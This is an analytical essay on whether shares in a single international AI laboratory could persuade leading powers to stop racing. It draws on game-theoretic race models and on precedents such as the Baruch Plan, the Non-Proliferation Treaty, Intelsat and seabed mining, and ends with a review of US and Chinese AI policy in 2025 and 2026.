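Expert estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are high enough to matter to a state deciding whether to join. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* assumes a 15 per cent risk in its model and cites surveys to support it. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but respondents give higher figures for a broader set of catastrophes that includes permanently losing control of AI. In data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such catastrophes. Earlier surveys put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The surveys asked different questions, so the choice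 of 15 per cent is a matter of judgement.

Some heads of AI companies give similar numbers. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". But none of them decides for a government, and the rule depends on the government's own estimate.

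The American reservation share also depends on how much of the danger the laboratory would remove. If the laboratory had a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, against 10 per cent in a race, the share would be 53 per cent instead of 40. If the laboratory were as dangerous as the race, the share would be 67 per cent, almost the same as with no danger at all. General surveys about AI don't settle how dangerous the laboratory would be, because they include no separate estimate for a single careful project.

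Under the most pessimistic estimates of risk, money hardly affects the decision to join. A worked example from the AI Futures Project puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if AI development proceeds at full speed and 40 per cent under strict safety rules. On those figures, the United States and China would both join the laboratory without being paid, even if it were no safer than development under those rules. However, the percentages are one research group's judgements, and most of the experts in the surveys are less pessimistic.

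### The temptation to cheat

The participation rule tests whether a state would sign. After signing, a state that secretly restarted its programme would have no rival, so it could expect to win unless it lost control of its AI or inspectors caught it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out when two rivals would honour a mutual pause on this basis. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one builds it alone, it either wins or causes a catastrophe. Breaking the pause is a bad gamble when the risk of catastrophe is above

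W / (W + X)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this comes to 10 per cent. A reader objects in a comment under the post that winning could be at least as good as a catastrophe is bad, which would raise the figure to 50 per cent or more.

In the worked example, W is 160 and X is 200, so the figure is 44 per cent. So between 25 and 44 per cent, both the United States and China would sign without any dividend and then have a reason to cheat.

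A dividend could help deter cheating, even though neither power needs one to sign. At a risk of 25 per cent, a secret programme would be worth 0.75 × 160 − 0.25 × 200 − 5 = 65 if nobody noticed it. Suppose that detection would end the cheat's dividend and restart the race. Without a dividend, the United States would stay honest only if it expected a 99 per cent chance of being caught, because a new race would do it very little harm. With a dividend of 40, a 38 per cent chance would be enough. China has more to fear from a new race, so the chance needed is 53 per cent without a dividend and 37 per cent with a dividend of 20.

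So if inspectors were reasonably good, money could do more to keep the leading powers in the laboratory than to bring them in. This is another reason to spread payments over the life of the treaty.

### RAND's model of a race to AGI

The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, uses very similar payoffs. Two equal countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to q. Both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates.

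Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − q)(A − B) > shared cost

The left side is the extra reward a country can expect from accelerating while its rival does not. If this reward exceeds the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to be cautious as long as the other is, but would accelerate if it expected the other to.

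The worked example shows how much a share of the money could change this. Suppose a cautious country has a 35 per cent chance of coming first, and the shared risk is a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 20. If only money matters, the gap between winning and losing is 50 and the reward for accelerating is 7.5. That is well below the expected loss, so the countries can cooperate. Adding security widens the gap to 250 and raises the reward to 37.5, which exceeds the expected loss and produces a prisoner's dilemma.

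If the two countries promise to split the money equally, each gets 35. The gap falls only to 200, because the money was a small part of it, and the reward for accelerating is 30. The countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the split, they could cooperate only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 19 per cent, and with it, only if the risk exceeded 15 per cent. Sharing the money would therefore change the outcome only if the risk lay between those two figures.

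Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Caution can then be worthwhile if it earns more than acceleration during the wait. With the original gap of 250 and a 10 per cent risk, accelerating brings a net gain of 17.5 when AGI arrives. To outweigh this, caution would have to earn about 2 a year more than acceleration if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and 17.5 a year more if the chance is 50 per cent.

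A laboratory could supply that extra income by paying dividends from narrow AI products long before it had any AGI to sell. This would be cheap while AGI seemed far away, but once governments thought AGI might arrive within a year or two, the laboratory probably could not pay enough.

The RAND model assumes that the countries are equals and agree about the risks and rewards, and Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among its limitations. The choice it models is also less drastic than joining a single laboratory, because both countries keep their programmes whichever pace they choose.

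*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* finds that the type of game depends on the gap in capability between the two states. When they are almost level, both are strongly tempted to rush, and they race unless they think a catastrophe would be extremely damaging. When one is far ahead, it may choose to pause out of caution while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Under the participation rule, nearly equal states give up little by signing an agreement, since neither expects to win. These results are compatible because the rule concerns whether to sign, while the paper concerns whether to keep pausing when the other side has paused. Two evenly matched powers might therefore sign an agreement readily but still doubt that the other will keep to it.

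*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a bleaker result. In a single encounter between the United States and China, both sides sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated encounters, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" all make the outcome worse. Root finds that cumulative dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation. This fits the worked example, in which a bargain that saves money is easily upset, but danger leaves much more room for agreement.

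### When the rival will race anyway

Danger lowers the smallest share a state would accept only if joining removes the danger. If China would race regardless, the United States would still face the risk of a catastrophe caused by Chinese AI after closing its own programme, and would have given up its chance of winning.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this problem. Two equal states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays its costs and keeps most of the value, V, if the AI is safe. The other receives a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. Since the loss is the same for the state that deploys and the state that waits, it cancels out when they compare the two, and a state gains by going first if

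(1 − 2S)(1 − r)V > k

The size of the catastrophe, X, does not affect when a state would rather go first. If r is 10 per cent, k is 5 and the loser gets nothing, each state would rather go first once V passes 5.6. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V passes 27.8. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both states rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

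Tan's remedies include sharing the prize. If the two states split it equally, going first brings no extra reward, and neither has a reason to rush. A smaller share can also be enough. Using the symbols of the participation rule, it is

S = rX / (k + 2rX)

With X at 200, the loser would need 22 per cent of the prize at a risk of 1 per cent, and 44 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. The necessary share rises with risk here, whereas in the worked example it falls. Tan asks how much sharing would make two active rivals wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. The greater the risk, the longer they should wait, so the reward for going first has to be smaller.

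Tan also recommends combining prize-sharing with verification. Early in a race, inspectors can reduce the pressure to rush by showing each state that its rival is far from AGI. Near the end, they may increase that pressure, because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first.

Tan's result comes closest to a published case for dividends between leading powers, but it depends on their being able to share the prize. With the security stake from the worked example, winning is still worth 200 more than losing, even after the states split the money equally. At a risk of 10 per cent and a programme cost of 5, going first would bring an expected advantage of 175, so both states would still rush.

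A treaty could avoid part of the problem by taking effect only when both the United States and China had ratified it. Neither would then have to close its programme while the other raced, and each could count removing the danger as a gain from joining.

In at least one model, danger can restrain a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI. At low levels of danger they race, and at intermediate levels they may either race or hold back. At high levels, holding back is stable but constant racing is not. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour restraint. The paper suggests that its results might apply to the United States and China. The companies in this model can respond to each other during development, whereas the states in Tan's model are already at the final decision on whether to deploy.

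*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a race between companies comes from wanting the prize. It models three laboratories as they move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. This takes 18 months when the laboratories race and would take 69 months under a common rule. If arriving early no longer improved a laboratory's chance of the prize, the extra risk from racing would fall by over 90 per cent if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and by 69 per cent if it is 25 per cent.

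The rest of the extra risk arises because each laboratory ignores much of the danger it creates for the others, and sharing the prize wouldn't change that. The result also depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. When Gan averages both orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 and 44 per cent of the extra risk. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces an assumed racing speed, so these percentages describe the model and don't measure how much real companies care about the prize.

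### What the calculation leaves out

The participation rule gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size. A government that fears defeat more than it desires victory would accept a smaller share. If the United States counted the −90 from losing as −180, its reservation share in a neutral laboratory without danger would fall from 67.5 per cent to 36 per cent.

The odds of winning can also change after signing. Suppose that in the money-only bargain the powers split the surplus equally and China receives 27.5 per cent. If China later came to believe it had more than a 45 per cent chance of winning a new race, this share would no longer be enough. A treaty could adjust the shares every few years, but the powers would then race for a larger share before every review.

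Suppose there is an even chance that the race ends with both powers building advanced AI at about the same time, in which case each gets 35 and neither gains security over the other. With a security stake of 100 and no danger, the smallest share in a neutral laboratory that the United States would accept falls from 67.5 to about 49 per cent, because it has less to give up by joining. China's rises from zero to about 11 per cent, because it needs the laboratory less for protection.

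The rule also treats a country's gains as its government's gains, although most of the money from winning would go to companies and their shareholders. Suppose the American government collects a quarter of the country's AI income in tax and the companies pay for the programme. In the money-only example, the treasury could then expect about 11 from a race, and the companies about 27. A finance minister who looked only at public revenue might accept 11 per cent of the dividend, but the companies would stand to lose their expected 27 and would have reason to fight the treaty in Congress.

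## What happened when leading powers were offered shares before

Past negotiations give some evidence about which considerations move real governments, a question that calculations with invented numbers can't settle. Since 1945, states have argued several times over how to share a technology or resource in which a few of them led. Four offers most resemble a share in the benefits of a single AI laboratory, and they differ most in how much they required a leading power to give up.

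| Offer | Who led | What the leaders would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with the Soviet Union working on its own bomb | Atomic weapons and national control of dangerous atomic work | Soviet Union refused |
| Atoms for Peace (1953) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states with nuclear weapons | Some peaceful technology, but no weapons | Nearly every state joined |
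| Intelsat, 1964 | United States | Sole ownership of a civilian satellite system | United States joined, Soviet Union stayed out |
| Seabed mining regime, 1982 | United States and other industrial states | Money, technology and some control over mining | Most joined after changes in 1994, but the United States did not |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the essential know-how and the only nuclear facilities of industrial size, according to an account published by the IAEA. The United Nations had just created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the commission based on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

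The proposed International Atomic Development Authority would have owned and controlled every dangerous part of the industry, including, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment. It would have licensed everything else and developed atomic energy on behalf of all nations. The plan closely resembled a single international AI laboratory in that it had one international owner, a ban on dangerous national work, and benefits for every member.

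A summary in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents records that the United States was willing, under effective control, to end its monopoly, dispose of its bombs and give its atomic secrets to an agency in which no nation had a veto. Other countries would receive the peaceful uses of atomic energy without paying for their own programmes. But the Soviet Union would have been giving up a bomb in return for an industry that did not yet exist. According to the IAEA account, nobody in 1946 knew how large the peaceful uses would be or when they would arrive.

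The two governments argued mainly about the veto and about who would disarm when. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in cases of atomic violations so that a majority could punish any violator. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had avoided the subject. Moscow had good reason to fear majority votes, since only Poland sided with it when the commission voted on the plan. Even if Washington considered an authority without a veto neutral, Stalin might have seen it as American-controlled.

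The dispute over timing was just as hard to settle. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Soviet Union wanted countries to abolish atomic weapons before they set up the authority. Moscow argued that until then the United States could use its monopoly to force the plan on everyone else. Baruch proposed that the United States reduce its arsenal in stages as international control took effect. Washington had a reason to go slowly. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the American government had rapidly demobilised its conventional forces, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, and relied on the bomb to offset them.

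Baruch's schedule would also have put the Soviet Union at greater risk than the United States if the plan had collapsed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so in late 1946 it was a little under three years from having one. If it had closed its programme then and the authority had broken down in 1950, it would still have needed about three years to build a bomb. American engineers already knew how to build one and could have replaced a dismantled arsenal much sooner. The laggard paid to pause in Stafford and Trager's model has the same weakness, because it gradually loses its ability to return to the race.

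Soviet documents suggest that better terms would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the last months of 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 Molotov publicly condemned it as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else".

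The cables also show how the Soviet Union managed its public position. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising its delegation, warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that a coherent counterproposal helped him do so. This doesn't show that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

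Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the commission, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A recollection from so long afterwards is weak evidence by itself, but the order of August 1945 supports it.

The commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss's report for the New York Herald Tribune, reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, says Gromyko objected to the loss of the veto. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the plan never took effect. The talks continued, and by November 1948 the delegates were discussing quotas for atomic production. Quotas were the closest thing in these negotiations to a guaranteed share, but the Soviet delegation's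 instructions described them as useless unless countries also banned the weapons.

It is less clear whether the United States would have kept its side of the bargain, because the Soviet Union refused the plan before Washington had to decide whether to hand over all its weapons. OSTI reports that American officials disagreed about the veto but considered no concessions on the overall proposal. In August 1946, while the talks continued, Truman signed a law that prevented the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

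### Peaceful technology for giving up the bomb

President Eisenhower dropped the idea of a single owner in his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech. He proposed that the atomic powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. Neither superpower would have to stop building bombs. The agency became the IAEA, founded in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes its original purpose as making the world safer by reducing countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA gives countries technical help and inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to a weapons programme.

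The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested weapons before 1967, so the treaty lets them keep their arsenals, although they promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

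The leading powers thus offered the benefits in return for a sacrifice by other countries. About 190 states eventually joined. Most had little prospect of building a bomb, though some, such as West Germany and Japan, certainly could have. France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty would have let them keep their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, and each had enemies that a supply of reactors would not deter.

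Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes how the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan agreed not to make nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. Fuel-making is sensitive because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Benefits can therefore persuade a state to give up a valuable technical option, at least when the state is small and relies on the United States for protection.

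Suppliers had their own reasons for sharing nuclear technology. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The pattern fitted strategic motives, such as strengthening allies, much better than a wish to reward countries for renouncing weapons. American officials also saw exports as a source of control. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council expected the US lead in peaceful atomic energy to make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, and a 1974 government study listed those countries' dependence on foreign supply as a way to keep influence over them.

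### Whether the aid slowed the spread of weapons

The bargain is based on the assumption that a country with reactors will have less reason to want a bomb. But reactors produce plutonium, and engineers who learn to run them gain skills that a weapons programme needs.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) used the same period and the same kind of agreements, which covered technology, materials and know-how, to compare countries that received more peaceful nuclear assistance with those that received less. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". India, one of the case studies, made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in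 a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Brown and Kaplow found a similar effect in the IAEA's own technical cooperation. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection that includes the study, report that this core activity of the agency increases the probability of proliferation. The risk comes from helping countries with the fuel cycle, which covers the making and reprocessing of nuclear fuel. This is awkward for the treaty, because technical cooperation is one of the rewards for giving up nuclear weapons.

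The governments in these studies chose whom to help and what to ask for, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A government that already wanted a bomb had a reason to sign as many agreements as it could. Suppliers liked to strengthen allies, and an ally with dangerous neighbours might want a bomb whether or not it received a reactor. Statistical controls for threats and alliances help, but they can't measure a leader's private intentions. Scholars also disagree about which kind of help matters. Kroenig took part in a published exchange with Fuhrmann (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010), and in a book that year he blamed a narrower category of help, sensitive assistance such as help with enrichment or reprocessing.

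Nuclear power stations seem to carry less risk than the agreements. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), counted 28 countries that had built, started building or inherited power reactors by 2009 without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. "Pursuing" means taking important steps towards a bomb, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology with no other use. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying an electricity grid. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but the energy programme came first only in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted a bomb.

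Thirty-three countries had a nuclear energy programme without having first sought weapons, and five of them later sought the bomb. That proportion means little without a comparison, so Miller also analysed each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start seeking weapons or, if they were already seeking them, to succeed. With so few cases, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, but a large one should have been visible.

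Miller argues that although reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, political pressure offsets that help. A nuclear energy programme attracts inspectors and gives intelligence agencies something to watch. In the 1970s the United States saw Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan trying to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, supposedly for energy, and stopped the sales or got the safeguards tightened. Secret programmes without power stations were harder to catch. American intelligence found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq in 1983, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a reactor. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon.

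An energy programme also gives a country something to lose. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The others had to import the rods, so sanctions could leave them short of electricity. In 1978 the United States began to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

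Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, using Yugoslavia under Tito as a case study. Miller lists Yugoslavia among the countries that considered a bomb but never took major steps towards one.

Alliances are a competing explanation for why so many countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. In the collection that Gartzke and Kroenig introduce, Bleek and Lorber find evidence that security guarantees reduce a country's incentive to build its own weapons. West Germany and Japan had both American reactors and American protection, so it's hard to say how much the reactors contributed. Protection is the likelier reason, because their main worry was a Soviet attack, which reactors did nothing to prevent.

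The studies disagree about whether aid helped or harmed, but none offers much evidence that peaceful technology alone persuaded countries to give up weapons they badly wanted. Aid worked best when recipients still depended on suppliers who were prepared to cut them off.

### Intelsat

The United States did agree to share ownership of one important technology, the first global system of communications satellites. Intelsat, the consortium that built and ran it, inspired Forethought's design for an AI laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the consortium began.

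The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first man, Yuri Gagarin, into space in 1961. But the United States was ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Two days after Gagarin's flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a Moon landing and a worldwide satellite network, and Kennedy announced both in May.

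The US government had three main reasons for making the satellite network international. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in a field where the United States was already ahead. It wanted to bring the service to developing countries first, to spread American influence and keep them from becoming communist. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States, from building a private monopoly. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The government preferred high satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These could reach poor countries through simpler stations, which the American military also wanted.

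Profit mattered to investors, but it was not one of the government's main reasons for sharing. Forethought also found no substantial foreign pressure on the government to share. The government committed to an international system before it consulted any partners or had a serious plan for how one would work.

Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to represent the United States. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a financial return, free access to the technical information, and the right to own their ground stations. Each country's companies received contracts in proportion to that country's investment if the companies' prices and quality were competitive.

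Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted some long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes. New members could take no more than 17 per cent in total, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

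With that majority, the United States could veto any decision but couldn't take every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least one European partner. The requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites if members had not agreed after 60 days. The three non-European partners could then supply the votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

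European governments had considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a group and got a promise to renegotiate the terms later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for speed and early control. It cared most about the early decisions because they would determine what kind of satellite the system used.

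Negotiations for permanent Intelsat agreements began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. Comsat lost management of the satellites after a transition that ended in 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. By then Intelsat had given the United States most of what it wanted. It had covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 Moon landing. Its members privatised it in 2001.

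The Soviet Union had little reason to join. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so it needed an international system less than others did, and a formula that based votes on international calls would have given it few. The United States didn't try very hard to bring the Soviet Union in either. It kept the first negotiations out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country.

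In 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote. It remained tiny beside Intelsat, but it gave the Soviet Union a system that the United States couldn't control. A larger share of Intelsat's profits wouldn't have changed the American majority in Intelsat, and joining would have helped the United States win a contest for prestige with the Soviet Union.

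Intelsat also required its members to give up much less than a sole AI laboratory would. Armed forces kept their own classified satellites, and no one had to stop building rockets. The United States shared a civilian service while keeping the military technology that mattered most to it. Civilian and military uses of AI would be much harder to separate, since a model that writes excellent software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

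### Mining the deep seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s only a few consortia from industrial countries, many of them with American members, had a realistic chance of collecting them. Developing countries wanted a share before the companies claimed the best sites. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to manage it.

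The convention gave the authority its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a licence would have to offer two sites of equal estimated value. It would mine one, and the authority would reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and guarantees, in proportion to their contributions to the UN budget, of which the United States then paid a quarter. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms, pay fees and part of their earnings to the authority, and accept limits on production that protected mines on land. The authority would share its income among the members, with particular attention to poor countries.

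When the conference voted in April 1982, 130 states supported the convention and 17 abstained, including the Soviet Union. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. President Reagan announced in July that the United States would not sign, although it accepted most of the parts that didn't deal with mining.

Reagan's demands earlier that year had been partly about money and partly about control. He wanted a treaty that would not deter mining or force companies to transfer technology. He also wanted the United States to have a decision-making role that reflected its interests and financial contribution, and not to be bound by amendments the Senate had not approved. Under the 1982 text, three-quarters of the members could eventually change the mining rules for everyone. He also objected to the precedent the treaty would set for other international organisations. The United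 States had an alternative to the treaty, because a 1980 law allowed it to license its own companies to mine the deep seabed.

By the early 1990s metal prices were low, commercial mining still seemed far off, and most industrial countries had not joined the convention. A new agreement in 1994 changed the terms to attract them. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin operating through joint ventures on commercial terms. It also set aside the rule that would have let three-quarters of the members rewrite the system.

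The agreement also offered the United States more control. It guaranteed a seat on the authority's council to the country with the largest economy in 1994, which was the United States. The seat would be in a group of four large consumers of minerals, any three of which could block the council's substantive decisions. Germany, Japan, France, Britain, China and Russia had all joined by the end of 1997, after the negotiators had reduced what industrial states would have to share and increased their power to block decisions.

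Even these changes did not persuade the United States to join. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block ratification. Opponents objected to losing sovereignty and paying royalties to an international body. Military leaders and many businesses supported membership, so the refusal is better evidence that a determined minority can keep a leading power out of a treaty than that this treaty was a bad bargain for the country as a whole.

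The American position hardened in 2025. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, including for mining beyond national waters. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. The authority and the Chinese government both objected that this would violate international law. In the same order, Trump had also asked officials to study whether an international mechanism for sharing the benefits of such mining was feasible, so his administration apparently objected less to sharing than to an authority that could decide who was allowed to mine.

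### What the four offers suggest about AI

Leading powers joined when they could keep the capability they valued most. The nuclear states kept their bombs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States kept its rockets and military satellites when it shared Intelsat. The Baruch Plan would have denied the bomb to both superpowers, and it failed. A sole AI laboratory is much closer to the Baruch Plan, since each leading power would have to close its frontier programme.

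Control also appears in the records far more often than income. The Soviet Union fought for its veto in 1946, and the United States insisted on a majority in Intelsat and demanded more power over the seabed. The seabed negotiators made their offer more attractive to rich countries by cutting the obligations to share. Money may still have mattered, because governments like to defend financial interests in the language of principle. But it is hard to find a leading power in these cases that gave up something important mainly because it expected payment.

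The second-ranked power was especially hard to satisfy. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and stayed out of Intelsat. Each would have placed it in a system where the United States expected to have most of the support or most of the votes. China might view a laboratory with an American majority similarly.

Four cases can't support a general law, however, and all four offers date from the Cold War. They are also weak evidence about very large dividends. The value of atomic energy was unknown in 1946, and the seabed had produced no commercial mining revenue by 2025. Forethought puts today's satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AI that could do all human work would be worth vastly more. No leading power has turned down a credible offer of such wealth, so no past refusal directly contradicts the argument that a small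 fraction of it would be enough.

Ownership of the technology also differs. In 1946 the American government owned the plants that made its bombs and could have transferred them by treaty. Private companies build frontier AI and own almost all of the specialised chips, so a government would have to buy them out, compel them or give them a place in the laboratory. Comsat is a useful precedent. Congress reserved half of its shares for communications companies, including AT&T, and sold the other half to the public. AT&T had hoped for a monopoly and instead became a shareholder in the new system. But today's AI companies would be giving up more than AT&T did, because they would lose their main business and AT&T lost one it had not yet built.

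Commercial use also makes a ban harder to keep. A country could do without nuclear weapons and still have electricity, but the best general-purpose AI may be the same product for a bank as for an army. Controls on supply could partly make up for this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* finds between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. Those companies could have the kind of hold over AI programmes that fuel suppliers have over reactors. That hold would be strongest over countries that can't make chips themselves, and so weakest over the United States.

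The greatest difference between these cases and superintelligence is the danger to the builder. An atomic bomb could start a war or explode by accident, but it could not make plans of its own. Stalin could therefore treat the bomb as protection against the United States, and he expected to be safer the sooner he had it. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have a reason to stop that no leading power had in these negotiations. Past refusals are a much better guide to how governments would act if they saw advanced AI as another bomb than if they feared losing control of it.

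## What the United States and China have said and done in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has offered either government a share in a single international laboratory, so we have to infer what might persuade them from their other decisions. Most of those decisions fit several motives. The most informative are those where a government gave up money for security or accepted some security risk for money.

### American plans and chip sales

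The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In its opening letter, President Trump called it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

A dividend could replace some of the economic benefits, but not dominance. A laboratory in which China had a veto would be incompatible with the aim of dominance, however large the dividend. One with an American majority, such as Forethought's, might be compatible, though the plan doesn't propose anything like it.

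Sales of AI chips to China are a better test of the administration's motives than its plans are, because they bring money and security into conflict. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to meet earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent.

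The chip sales to China are some evidence that the administration treats AI at least partly as an industry, since a government convinced that AI would soon decide the balance of power would hardly sell its main rival powerful chips for a quarter of the proceeds. The sales don't show that the government wanted the revenue for itself. On $20 billion of sales it would collect $5 billion, about a tenth of one per cent of what it raises in a year. Nvidia's income was a larger consideration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason in July 2025, which was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that reasoning, the sales protect America's rank as well as its income.

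The administration has also kept the best American chips out of the bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, after Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, including chips that they rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

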